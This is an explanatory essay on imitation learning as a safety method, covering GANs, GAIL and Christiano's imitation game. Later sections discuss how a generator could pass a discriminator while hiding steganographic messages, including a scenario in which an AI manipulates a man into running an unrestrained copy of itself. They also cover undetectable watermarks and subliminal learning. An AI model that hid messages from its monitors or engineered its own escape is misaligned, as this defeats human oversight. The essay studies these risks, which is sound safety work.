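- **Unlimited capacity.** The discriminator can take any value at each x, and the generator can produce any distribution. Real networks have a fixed size, and a discriminator of limited size can miss differences altogether.
- **Unlimited data.** The sums in V use the true distribution H, but the trainers have only a finite set of examples. Against a discriminator of unlimited capacity, matching that set perfectly would mean reproducing the examples themselves.
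- **Convergence.** The discriminator reaches its best response each time the generator changes, and the generator reaches the minimum.

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to GANs, describes this version of the game as interesting mostly because it is easy to analyse. It notes that Goodfellow and colleagues proved convergence for players who update their policies "directly in function space", which means they can freely change the value of D or M at each point. In practice, training adjusts a network's shared parameters, so a change that improves the output at one point can worsen it at another.

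### From single samples to behaviour

A GAN's discriminator judges samples that have no effect on one another, whereas a driver's actions affect what comes next. For example, a small turn of the wheel changes what the driver sees a second later.

Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, divide imitation learning methods into those that copy behaviour directly and those that first infer the demonstrator's goal. Direct copying, or *behavioural cloning*, uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. An early success was ALVINN, a neural network driving program from 1988. The drawback is that errors build up. A cloned driver that drifts slightly towards the kerb reaches a position that the human never recorded, has learned little about what to do there, and drifts further.

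*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the goal, avoids this build-up of errors because it evaluates whole runs. But it usually has to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem each time it revises its estimate of the goal. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked whether a program could learn the behaviour directly, without inferring the goal, and still avoid the build-up.

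They start from a policy's *occupancy measure*, which records how often the policy leads to each combination of a state s and an action a:

ρ(s, a) = π(a|s) Σ γᵗ P(state at step t is s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over all steps t. Among policies that depend only on the current state, each has a different occupancy measure, so the measure determines the policy. If a driver's entries for a wet bend are 0.2 for braking and 0.3 for coasting, the driver brakes there 40% of the time. A policy's expected total cost is the sum of ρ(s, a) c(s, a), where c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s. A policy that matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure therefore has the same expected cost as the demonstrator under any cost function.

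Ho and Ermon show that inverse reinforcement learning does this matching indirectly. The matching problem is to find the most random policy whose measure ρ_M(s, a) equals the demonstrator's measure ρ_H(s, a) at every state and action. A standard way to solve a problem with constraints like these is to give each state-action pair a penalty, which rises when the learner visits the pair more often than the demonstrator and falls when it visits less often. These penalties form a cost function. Inverse reinforcement learning finds this function, and so solves the *dual* of the matching problem. Reinforcement learning with the final penalties then recovers the matching policy. The match is exact if the cost function is unrestricted.

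Ho and Ermon explain why an exact match is of no practical use. The demonstrations are a finite sample, so in a large environment most of the demonstrator's estimated occupancy values will be exactly zero. A learner that matched these values exactly could never enter the situations missing from the data. In their hardest task, which uses a simulated human body, each state consists of 376 numbers and each action of 17, but the smallest set of demonstrations contained only about 4,000 points (80 runs of about 50 steps).

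This matters for the safety argument because an action may be missing from the data either because the demonstrator would never do it or because the occasion did not come up. For example, a recording may contain no emergency stop because the driver did not need to make one. A useful learner has to be free to enter situations outside the recording, and its designers then depend on the discriminator to judge correctly what a human would have done there.

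### How GAIL works

Ho and Ermon replaced exact matching with a penalty that grows smoothly as the two occupancy measures move apart. Abbeel and Ng's method already has this form, with a penalty that depends on a fixed list of features. If no weighting of those features explains the demonstrator's behaviour, the learner can match them all and still behave differently. Ho and Ermon chose a penalty that allows any cost function, as long as it is negative everywhere, and that adapts to the demonstrations. It turns out to be the best score that a discriminator can reach in the GAN game. The complete objective is

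Σ ρ_M(s, a) ln D(s, a) + Σ ρ_H(s, a) ln(1 − D(s, a)) − λ · entropy(π)

The discriminator is trained to raise this quantity and the policy to lower it. In GAIL, D is high for the learner and low for the demonstrator, the reverse of the GAN convention. The last term rewards the policy for randomness, weighted by λ, which the designers set. With an ideal discriminator, the objective again becomes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, this time between the two occupancy measures, apart from the randomness term and some constants.

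Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator slightly, so that it better separates these records from the demonstrations.
3. Adjust the policy slightly by reinforcement learning, with ln D(s, a) as the cost of taking action a in state s.

If the discriminator gives a combination a 90% probability of coming from the learner, its cost is ln 0.9, or about −0.1. At 10%, the cost is lower, about −2.3, so the policy shifts towards combinations like the second. The policy step also counts the costs of everything that follows an action, which is how GAIL deals with the errors that build up in behavioural cloning. For example, drifting towards the kerb has a high total cost even if each turn of the wheel looks normal, because it leads to positions where the human was never seen.

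Unlike Abbeel and Ng's classifier, GAIL's discriminator trains only on records from the latest policy. GAIL makes the endless cycle less likely by keeping the discriminator's parameters from round to round and by updating the policy with trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Neither feature amounts to the rule Christiano recommended.

Christiano had asked for something very like GAIL. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, on Arbital, he hoped to see neural networks replace the support vector machine, perhaps in the game of Go, and wrote that he knew of no such work. Ho and Ermon used neural networks for both the policy and the discriminator. They did not cite his posts, and they presented their method as a faster alternative to inverse reinforcement learning.

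### What the GAIL experiments found

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure walk. The demonstrations came from programs they had trained on each task's true cost function, which the learners were never given. They varied the number of demonstrations and compared GAIL with behavioural cloning and two versions of apprenticeship learning. The table gives average scores for the smallest number of demonstrations on each task; higher is better.

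| Task | Demonstrations | Random actions | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1 | 19 | 72 | 200 | 200 |
| Acrobot | 1 | −200 | −131 | −77 | −75 |
| Mountain Car | 1 | −200 | −137 | −102 | −99 |
| Reacher | 4 | −43 | −11 | −67 | −4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
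| Ant | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |

GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance, on a scale where random actions score zero. Behavioural cloning caught up on some tasks as the data grew, such as Hopper, where it scored 3,384 with 25 demonstrations, against 3,561 for GAIL. On Humanoid, it reached only 5,661 even with 240 demonstrations. The older apprenticeship learning methods did well on the simplest tasks but worse than random actions on Ant.

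The exception was Reacher, a task in which an arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored lower than random actions did. Adding a small reward for randomness raised its score only to −32, and behavioural cloning did better with the same data.

These results are impressive but indirect evidence about imitation. Ho and Ermon measured success at the task, and did not report how often a discriminator could still tell the learner from the demonstrator. On Humanoid, the learner even outscored its demonstrator on average, which an exact copy would do only by chance. Scores also varied a good deal around their averages. On Walker, with four demonstrations, the mean was 4,878 and the standard deviation was 2,848.

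Each figure for the harder tasks is an average over 50 runs. A failure that occurs once in a thousand runs would not appear in those 50 about 95% of the time, so these averages fall far short of the guarantees that Taylor and colleagues had in mind. Researchers later ran experiments specifically on GAIL's rare failures.

### Where the safety proposals differ

The four methods share a structure but differ in what the discriminator receives as input. Abbeel and Ng's classifier receives averages over whole runs. A GAN's discriminator receives one sample, and GAIL's receives one state and one action. Christiano's Eva receives an entire output and enough information to understand the situation.

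A discriminator that judges one step at a time can miss a dangerous pattern. Suppose a nurse gives a patient one dose a day, in the morning or the evening with equal probability, and never both. A program that tosses a coin each morning and each evening also gives a dose on half of all mornings and half of all evenings. If the recorded state includes the time of day but not whether the patient has already had the dose, the two occupancy measures are identical, and no discriminator given only single steps can do better than chance. Yet the program gives a double dose one day in four, which a discriminator given whole days would quickly detect.

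Christiano argued on Arbital that imitating whole trajectories can make the learner roughly as good as the demonstrator by every standard the classifier can learn to recognise. This is harder with single steps, because a classifier may recognise a winning game without being able to tell a good move from a bad one. He suggested that the demonstrator and the learner attach an explanation to each step, to give the classifier more to judge.

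The proposal and GAIL also differ in when actions are judged. Eva compares two proposed actions before anyone carries them out, whereas GAIL's learner has to act first. On Humanoid it trained on 1,500 batches of 50,000 steps, or 75 million steps, many of them nothing like the demonstrator's. This is harmless in a simulator but could do a great deal of harm elsewhere. Judging actions after they are taken also weakens Christiano's claim that nothing in the game optimises for consequences. A GAIL policy learns to bring about situations that the discriminator rates as human-like, so training does select actions for their effects, though only for how human-like those effects are.

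The methods also call for discriminators of different strength. Houshalter wanted one with more computing power than the generator, and Christiano hoped for an Eva that could recognise a catastrophe in advance. Ho and Ermon, by contrast, gave both of their networks the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units. Christiano also noted on Arbital that experiments with GANs had shown the need to keep the generator and discriminator roughly equal. This is partly because, under the objective V and with the usual kind of output layer, the signal the generator gets through the discriminator shrinks in proportion to D(x). When the discriminator is 99.9% sure that every sample is fake, the generator learns almost nothing. A discriminator strong enough for the safety argument could therefore be too strong to train a much weaker generator.

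In GANs and GAIL, the demonstrations are fixed. In Ho and Ermon's setting, the learner cannot ask for more during training, though they expected that methods that consult the demonstrator would eventually need less data. Christiano's main addition to these methods is that the human, Hugh, changes how he works so that the AI, Arthur, can copy him.

The methods also differ in when they use the discriminator. GANs and GAIL use it constantly during training and not at all afterwards. In Christiano's design for everyday use, occasional checks continue for as long as the system operates and also supply new training data. Occasional checks would not have worked for GAIL's small networks, which needed hundreds of rounds of feedback to learn a single task. Christiano had in mind far more capable learners, which could generalise from a few judged decisions to all the others.

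## What happens when the machine cannot do the task as a human does it?

The safety argument assumes that the generator can produce outputs in nearly the same proportions as the human. In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano argued that most realistic systems won't be able to do this in any rich domain, because a machine can far surpass people at some things and still fail to match them at others. Training then yields the closest copy the machine can produce, which may be useless.

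The problem is easier to solve when the machine and the human differ only in their bodies. Christiano proposed comparing the AI with a person who operates the same robot by remote control, so that both send the same kind of commands. A person steering a slow robot arm is slow too, which removes the mismatch. But a robot may also fail to learn a behaviour that its body allows. In a later forum discussion of the post, a commenter listed several possible reasons: the model is too small, there is too little data, training gets stuck, or the robot has never practised anything like the human's behaviour.

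### The block-stacking example

In Christiano's example, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. Its designers want it to stack the blocks slowly every time.

Each trial ends in a fast success, a slow success or a failure. Failure is the only outcome the person and the robot share. The table applies the measures from earlier sections to robots that fail at different rates and stack slowly when they succeed. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

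| Robot's failure rate | Jensen–Shannon divergence | KL(M‖H) | Best accuracy, one output | Best accuracy, one output from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.693 | infinite | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 0.658 | infinite | 97.5% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0.609 | infinite | 97.5% | 98.8% |
| 100% | 0.593 | 3.0 | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The robot the designers want, in the first row, has the worst score in every column. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which an ideal GAN minimises, is lowest for the robot that always fails. The slope of the divergence with respect to the failure rate q is ½ ln(q / (q + 0.05)). This is negative for every q, so failing more often always improves the score, although going from 50% to 100% improves it by less than 0.02.

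KL(M‖H) is infinite for any robot that ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. For the robot that always fails, it is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. KL(H‖M) is infinite for every robot in the table, so it doesn't help.

When a discriminator sees one output at a time, its accuracy is the same for every robot failure rate of at least 5%. At those rates, its best rule is to attribute every failure to the robot, which is wrong only for the person's failures, or 2.5% of all outputs. In Christiano's game, Eva instead sees one output from each player. She can confuse them only when both fail, which happens in a fraction 0.05q of rounds, and she then guesses right half the time. Her accuracy is 1 − 0.025q, which falls as q rises, so Arthur does best by always failing.

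Christiano's claim that always failing is the "best" mimicry under many natural definitions therefore holds for most of these measures. It also holds for the chance that the person and the robot do the same thing in a given trial, which is 0.05q and peaks at 5% when the robot always fails.

The robot that always fails does something humans also do, but twenty times as often. That would matter more if the shared outcome were dangerous. Suppose people make some serious mistake once in a thousand trials, and the robot can copy the mistake but not their usual method. If the robot always makes the mistake, its KL(M‖H) is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. If it uses a careful method that people never use, its KL(M‖H) is infinite. The designers could tell that something was wrong, because even the best match in the table leaves the discriminator right 97.5% of the time. But training the robot to lower its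 KL(M‖H) would still favour the serious mistake over the careful method.

Christiano concluded that an approximate imitator comes with no guarantee that it "won't do anything I wouldn't do". He added that people should not even want that guarantee, because the right behaviour in this case is to stack slowly, which the human never does.

Later theory supports him. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, study learners that cannot reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour. They analyse an algorithm that picks, from a finite list of policies, the one whose states and actions are closest to the demonstrator's. With high probability, its shortfall in reward is at most

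3/(1 − γ) × (closest achievable distance) + (sampling error)

where the distance is twice the total variation distance and γ is again the factor that discounts later steps. More demonstrations shrink the sampling error but leave the first term as it is. If each attempt at stacking counts as a single decision, so that γ is zero, the closest achievable distance is 1.9 and the first term is 5.7. Rewards in this setting run from 0 to 1, so the bound permits any shortfall at all, including that of a robot that always fails. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that learns basketball from a person but cannot jump high enough to dunk. It ought to learn a layup instead, even though the person never showed it one.

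In the later discussion, Christiano explained that he was thinking mostly of the AI-assisted demonstrators used in bootstrapping when he wrote the post. Another participant pointed out that the learner will run out of capacity after enough rounds of bootstrapping.

### Changing the measure of similarity

Christiano's first answer was to return to maximisation. The system could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or choose the action that a human rater would score as the best reproduction of the intended behaviour. He considered this sensible, and the only response anyone really understood at the time. But it can bring back the problems with maximisation that made imitation attractive.

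Another option is to keep imitation but count some differences as larger than others. One participant in the discussion suggested the *Wasserstein metric*, which measures how far one would have to move the outcomes of one distribution to turn it into the other. Suppose the designers set the distance between a fast and a slow success at 1, and the distance between any success and a failure at 10. The robot that always fails is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 away from the person. The robot that always stacks slowly is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 away, and one that stacks slowly but fails 5% of the time is closest, at 0.95. This favors a sensible robot only because the designers already knew that speed mattered less than success. Nobody has an equally obvious distance for written answers to questions.

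*Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicat, 2016) describes several ways to favour the aspects of behaviour that matter most. The simplest is *moment matching*. If people answer a question with a number, the system can fit a bell curve to their answers and draw its own answers from the curve, which copies their average and spread but nothing else. A more elaborate version uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward, on the assumption that the person pursues it imperfectly, and then runs an equally imperfect program with the same reward.

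Taylor also suggested adding scores together. A *proper scoring rule* grades predictions so that the true distribution earns the best average score, and the sum of two such rules is also proper. A system could earn one score for the probability it gives to the person's actual actions and another for matching chosen averages. An exact copy would still score best, but if the system cannot produce one, the weights on the two scores influence which kind of match it sacrifices. With the blocks, adding the squared difference between the two success rates to the Jensen–Shannon divergence lowers the best-scoring failure rate from 100% to about 13%.

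Taylor warned that the safety of such metrics is unclear, because a system may be acting dangerously wherever it departs from the human way of doing a task. Moment matching shows how this could happen. Suppose a doctor prescribes 10 mg half the time and 20 mg the other half. A bell curve with the same mean (15 mg) and standard deviation (5 mg) produces a dose above 30 mg about once in 740 times, though this doctor never gives one that high. Taylor's own concern was *edge instantiation*, the tendency of a strong optimiser to satisfy its goal in an extreme way nobody intended. She hoped that the inaccuracies in a crude model of the person would not cause this, and wanted researchers to look for realistic cases where they did.

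### Meeting halfway

Christiano's other answer keeps the same measure but changes how the human demonstrator behaves. In his Arbital post on meeting halfway, Hugh, the demonstrator, still has to succeed at the task, but he also tries to make Eva, the discriminator, mistake him for Arthur, the machine. In the blocks example, Hugh slows down to 10 seconds. Arthur can then copy him exactly, so Eva's best accuracy falls from at least 97.5% to 50%.

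The game ends when Eva cannot tell Hugh from Arthur, when Hugh cannot succeed while looking like Arthur, or when Arthur cannot look like Hugh. Christiano argued that Arthur can learn any task within the *intersection* of his abilities and Hugh's, relative to what Eva can learn. By his definition, a task lies in the intersection unless Eva can learn to sort all the successful methods of doing it into a "human" group, none of which Arthur can learn, and a "machine" group, none of which Hugh can learn.

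Stacking blocks is in the intersection of what Hugh and Arthur can do. Hugh can learn the slow method and Arthur already knows it, so whichever of them Eva associates with that method, the other can use it too. Moving across a room may be outside the intersection. In Christiano's example, Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl. Both can get across, but Eva can always tell them apart by how they move, so the intersection contains no way of moving.

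Christiano reached the definition by asking what would follow if training failed. If Arthur fails at the task, Eva can distinguish him from Hugh, because Hugh always succeeds and Eva can recognise success. Arthur stays stuck only if Eva can also distinguish any successful method he could learn from the methods open to Hugh, which is the distinction the definition draws. A task outside the intersection is therefore one that Arthur cannot do in a human-like way, and Christiano thought that no scheme of this kind should be expected to do better.

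A system limited to the abilities that the human and the machine share can be much weaker than either, and a later commenter called this the worst of both worlds. Christiano had already proposed in the post to build back up to Arthur's full abilities by bootstrapping, though he was less sure of this step than of bootstrapping in systems that seek human approval.

### What the human needs to know about the discriminator

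Christiano's follow-up post on Arbital illustrates the method with a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the learner cannot do, so Eva may learn the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. A learner that trains against this rule will keep trying to collect stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. To prevent this, the human examines what Eva has learned and stops collecting stars, while still trying for a high score. Eva then trains again and finds another difference, and the process repeats.

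This works only if Hugh, the human, can find out what gives him away. He might be able to see Eva's rule directly, for example if a linear classifier puts a large weight on stars. For cases where he can't, Christiano suggested giving Hugh detailed feedback so that he can learn by trial and error, or training Eva to explain its judgments. Eva can also commit to one model before Hugh begins, so that he doesn't have to understand everything Eva might learn. A large neural network that recognises its opponent through thousands of faint cues would be little use to him.

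Hugh also has to be physically and mentally able to act like the machine. If he and the machine take very different routes through the game, he may need AI assistance. For example, he could send an avatar short orders such as "move to this point", or a program could search for a route close to his own that Eva mistakes for Arthur's.

Adapting in this way weakens the safety argument, because Hugh's record of avoiding catastrophes comes from his ordinary way of working and is weaker evidence about what he will now demonstrate. Some habits that distinguish him from Arthur may also be precautions. If Arthur cannot learn to check a car's mirrors as a person does, Eva will treat mirror checks as a sign of a human, and Hugh could look more like Arthur by leaving them out. Hugh has to notice that mirror checks, unlike collecting stars, are worth keeping, even if training then fails.

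Christiano expected something similar to happen without any formal procedure, because researchers already choose tasks their systems can do and methods their systems can copy. He later mentioned meeting halfway as a possible defence against a learner that exploits flaws in its overseer's judgment. He called it tricky but maybe helpful, and thought designers would have to fix such flaws anyway.

### Demonstrators who adapt to robots

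Robotics researchers have since built systems in which people change their movements to suit a machine. Nechyporenko, Hoque and colleagues (2024), in *ARMADA*, asked 15 people to do three household tasks with their bare hands, such as pulling a tissue from a box. The researchers then replayed the recorded movements on real robot arms. Only 1.3% of the replays succeeded when people moved naturally, compared with 71.1% when they wore a headset showing a virtual robot that followed their hands. After the virtual robot disappeared, the rate was about 33%, so people had learned some of the robot's limits. Everyone went through the conditions in this order, and only the last two came with instructions to control the robot, so practice and instructions may account for some of the gain.

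Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara (2026), in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, went on to train robots from such demonstrations. Their system predicts how far a robot would stray from each movement when trying to copy it. It shows the person the result in colour afterwards, makes the handle vibrate during the movement, or does both. Like Hugh with his blocks, people slowed to the robot's speed limit and kept within its reach. On a peg-insertion task, robots succeeded in 90% of trials when demonstrators had received both kinds of feedback and in none when they had received neither. The system also discarded movements that the robot could not copy, so the improvement did not come only from the demonstrators' adaptation. On a second task, tracing circles, people who received only the vibrations reported more effort and frustration.

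This feedback is easy to understand because it concerns a few physical limits. *FeasibleCap* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone-based system that calculates directly from a model of the robot whether the arm can reach a position, turn its joints fast enough and avoid hitting itself. It shows the person the result as green, yellow or red. Christiano's Hugh would need similar guidance about what a system can *learn*, but no such formula exists for that.

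When the demonstrator is a program, it can adapt to the learner automatically. Messikommer, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Student-Informed Teacher Training*, reward a teacher program for doing the task and subtract the KL divergence between its choice of action and the student's. In one test, the teacher could tell safe squares in a maze from deadly lava, but the student could not. An ordinary teacher took the path through the maze, which its student could not follow. The adapted teacher went around the maze, and its student reached the goal in every test run. The benefit was smaller for a simulated drone that used a camera to avoid pillars. The student succeeded 46% of the time, compared with 38% for the same design without the teacher's adaptation and 5% for behavioural cloning. Unlike Hugh, this teacher may give up some of its own success to match the student more closely, depending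 on how heavily the designers weight the penalty.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, found that a teacher that nearly always succeeds can still teach badly. Their teacher, a scripted program, put letter-shaped pegs into slots in a simulator and held each peg still for a moment before letting go. The student had no memory, so once it was holding a peg still, it kept receiving the same image, kept predicting "hold" and never let go. One version failed in all 240 attempts. The person's occasional failure with the blocks could likewise become the robot's only behaviour. The team shortened the pauses, added demonstrations of recovery from errors, and made several other changes to the teacher. With the same network and 32% more data, the score on this task rose from 0.44 to 0.82. The team had no discriminator to identify the troublesome behaviours, so they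 found each one by studying the student's failures by hand.

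## Can an output pass the discriminator and still differ in a way that matters?

A machine could pass the test while doing something that no human does. In Jessica Taylor's example on Arbital, people always produce photos of cat drawings. A generator learns to produce such photos too, but it hides messages in them, a technique called *steganography*. The discriminator cannot detect the messages, so it cannot tell the generator's photos from the people's, and training does not discourage the messages.

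### The exchange of 2016

Taylor raised this problem in the comments under Houshalter's post about an AI that pretends to be human. Houshalter was relying on the discriminator's greater computing power to catch any tricks, but admitted that this might not be possible. Taylor replied that encrypting a message is far easier than detecting an encrypted message without the key, so the discriminator would need exponentially more computing power.

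Suppose the discriminator can recognise a message only by trying every possible key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ values, so each extra bit doubles the discriminator's work and adds almost nothing to the generator's. If the discriminator's computer becomes a million times faster, it can search keys only about 20 bits longer, since 2²⁰ is about a million, and the generator can cancel that gain by adding 20 bits to its key.

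In Taylor's scenario, an AI hides an encrypted message in the pictures it publishes, and the message looks like random noise to the discriminator. The AI encrypts it with a *public key* that a man called Bob has put on the internet, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only Bob can decrypt. Bob suspects that the pictures contain stock tips for him, so he tries to decrypt them. He finds tips, along with text that manipulates him into running an unrestrained copy of the AI. Houshalter saw no reasonable situation in which people would communicate with the AI through encryption, and thought that an AI which asked for encryption would give itself away, but the AI in this scenario can use Bob's key without asking.

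Houshalter called this possible but very unlikely. The AI would have to produce large files such as images, know that someone intended to decode them, and get past statistical tests, which is hard because the finest detail in a real image is not purely random. If the risk was serious, the operators could show the outputs to a small group instead of publishing them. Taylor agreed that the scheme made the AI's task harder but expected it to control only AIs of limited ability.

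Christiano argued more generally that altering a generator's outputs in an important way takes less computation than noticing the alteration, because the generator needs to choose only one change while the discriminator has to consider all of them. Houshalter's objections make Bob's story less plausible but don't remove this asymmetry. The length of the output matters more. Armstrong's adviser, which names one stock out of a thousand, can hide about 10 bits of information, whereas a picture or a long essay can hide a detailed message.

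### Why the discriminator cannot look inside the generator

A message has to exist somewhere in the generator's calculations before it reaches the picture. Christiano considered the same problem elsewhere for systems that seek a judge's approval, and thought the best hope was to show the judge the system's internal state, meaning the intermediate numbers a network computes to produce its output.

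He pointed out that this cannot work in the guessing game, because only the generator's outputs come with an internal state, so the discriminator could identify every one of them without looking at the picture. Arthur, the generator in Christiano's game, would then lose every round however well he copied Hugh, and training on his score would no longer improve his copying. Attaching invented internal states to the human's outputs would probably just train the discriminator to recognise invented states. An inspector could still use the internal state to search for hidden messages, but that is a different test from guessing who produced the output. Taylor's own remedy was to replace the game with predictive training.

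### Can an undetectable difference exist?

Taylor's objection holds only if some differences escape every practical discriminator and training leads the generator to produce one of them. Mathematical results bear mainly on the first condition.

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that a discriminator of limited size can accept a generator with very little variety. Suppose a generator only picks at random from a fixed list of m human answers. For any one discriminator, the average verdict on the list will probably be close to the average verdict on all human answers, much as an opinion poll comes close to the views of a whole country. If verdicts lie between 0 and 1, the chance that the two averages differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). For N different discriminators, the chance that the list exposes the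 generator to even one of them is at most

2N e^(−2mε²)

The number of different discriminators, N, grows exponentially with the number of adjustable parameters, p, so ln N is roughly proportional to p. A list of roughly p/ε² human answers is therefore enough to keep every discriminator's advantage below ε, apart from logarithmic factors. For example, if a discriminator has 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each, N is at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, and almost any list of 600,000 human answers keeps the advantage of every such discriminator below 0.1. Training the discriminator on more human answers doesn't help, because the bound covers every discriminator of that size, however it is trained.

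Passing still has some value. Arora and colleagues also proved that, with enough training examples, a generator that passes all discriminators of a given size on those examples will do nearly as well on new ones. And a generator that repeats human answers gives only answers that humans give, though it could leave out warnings or refusals that matter for safety.

Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, checked whether real GANs lack variety in this way. Their test uses the *birthday paradox*, the fact that among only 23 people, two probably share a birthday. They drew a batch of generated images, had a program select the 20 most similar pairs, and looked for duplicates by eye. If batches of s images usually contain a duplicate, the generator probably produces only about s² different images.

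When a standard GAN was trained on more than 200,000 photos of celebrities, a batch of about 400 faces it generated had at least a 50% chance of containing near-duplicates. This suggests it could produce fewer than about 160,000 distinct faces, which is less variety than in the training set. The duplicates were not copies of training photos. Another GAN design needed batches of 1,000 to produce duplicates as often, which suggests about a million distinct faces. As the researchers enlarged the standard GAN's discriminator, the estimated variety grew almost proportionally before levelling off. These estimates are rough because one very common image could produce duplicates even if the rest were varied, but in that case the GAN would still be failing to match the real distribution.

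*Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) argues that designers can in principle make a generator's outputs more varied by fitting the discriminator to a specific family of generators. But in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) found that, if a common assumption in cryptography holds, the outputs of some simple generators differ from the real data in ways that even much larger discriminators cannot detect.

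The assumption concerns *pseudorandom generators*, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that no efficient test can tell from a truly random string. For example, a program that stretches 100 random bits into 200 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. The total variation distance between its output and true randomness is at least 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so a discriminator with unlimited time would almost never be wrong, but an efficient one would do hardly better than chance.

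Chen and colleagues built this idea into small neural networks with a fixed number of layers. The networks' outputs stay far from the target in Wasserstein distance, but no discriminator network can tell the two apart if its size grows only polynomially with the problem's size and its output doesn't change too abruptly. In an experiment, a discriminator trained by standard methods could not distinguish one such generator's output from random data. Houshalter's larger computer is therefore not enough in general. However, the researchers constructed these generators by hand and did not show that training would find them.

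Research on *watermarks* comes closer to Taylor's hidden messages. A watermark is a hidden signal that lets the holder of a secret key recognise a model's output. It is *undetectable* if no efficient program without the key can tell the marked model from the original, even when it can put any query to both. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, notes that undetectability is achievable for images as well as text, though not against a discriminator with unlimited computing power. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) proves that an undetectable scheme exists under certain conditions, if a particular problem about finding a hidden pattern in noisy data is hard to solve.

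These results weaken Houshalter's point about statistical tests. Crudely replacing an image's fine detail with noise may leave evidence, but no efficient test can find an undetectable watermark. If a generator's outputs already pass for human, adding such a watermark will not make them fail.

### Does training give the generator a reason to hide anything?

In the thread under Houshalter's post, Christiano doubted that his point about the asymmetry was relevant unless there was a good reason to give the generator a goal besides imitation. If the generator is trained only to imitate, a hidden message cannot improve its score and may lower it. Houshalter's generator also had to give answers that worked, so a hidden message could improve its score if it helped an answer succeed. Christiano added, however, that behaviour which training neither rewards nor penalises might still be a problem.

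Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found hidden information in a system that had a second goal besides passing the discriminator. CycleGAN trains one generator to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn maps back into photographs. Discriminators check that the maps look like real maps and the photographs like real photographs. Training also penalises the system if a photograph that goes through both generators comes back changed. A map without hidden information can't meet this requirement, because many different photographs correspond to the same map. A street map does not show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, for example.

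The researchers trained the system on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 passes through the data. They then tested it on a new photograph that showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on the generated map, yet the second generator restored the dots exactly. The map contained the missing details as faint variations in colour. Adding random noise of about 1% of the brightness range, too weak to see, almost completely disrupted the reconstruction, as did saving the map as a compressed JPEG.

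The difference was detectable in this case, because when the researchers increased the contrast, they could see a signal in the generated map that was missing from a real one. The discriminator had not learned to prevent it. The second generator learned to read the signal, becoming more sensitive to tiny changes as training went on. Nobody had asked the system to hide information, but the score rewarded it for doing so. Chu and colleagues attributed this to the reconstruction goal combined with the difference in detail between photographs and maps, and suggested giving the map an extra channel for the missing information.

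### Subliminal learning

Outputs can also carry an unwanted influence when no part of the training rewards hiding it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could pick up another model's preferences from apparently unrelated data, which they called *subliminal learning*. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment and extended it to new preferences:

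1. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, actor or politician.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and collected 30,000 replies.
3. They filtered the replies and kept 10,000.
4. They trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on these replies.
5. They trained a control student on numbers from a model without the instruction, and asked both students about their favourites.

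In the most striking case, with the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of the Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. Yet a simple classifier could hardly tell a teacher's number lists from the control lists. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random teacher list above a random control list, was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5.

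The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. It reversed for some animals. Qwen students of elephant-loving teachers, for example, named elephants less often than the control student did.

If a score of 0.53 on single lists reflects a real difference, a discriminator that judged the whole data set would detect it easily. If the classifier's ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, 0.53 puts their centres about a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Averaging over 10,000 independent lists makes the spread 100 times smaller, so the averages would differ by more than ten of these smaller standard deviations. The student also learns from all 10,000 lists together.

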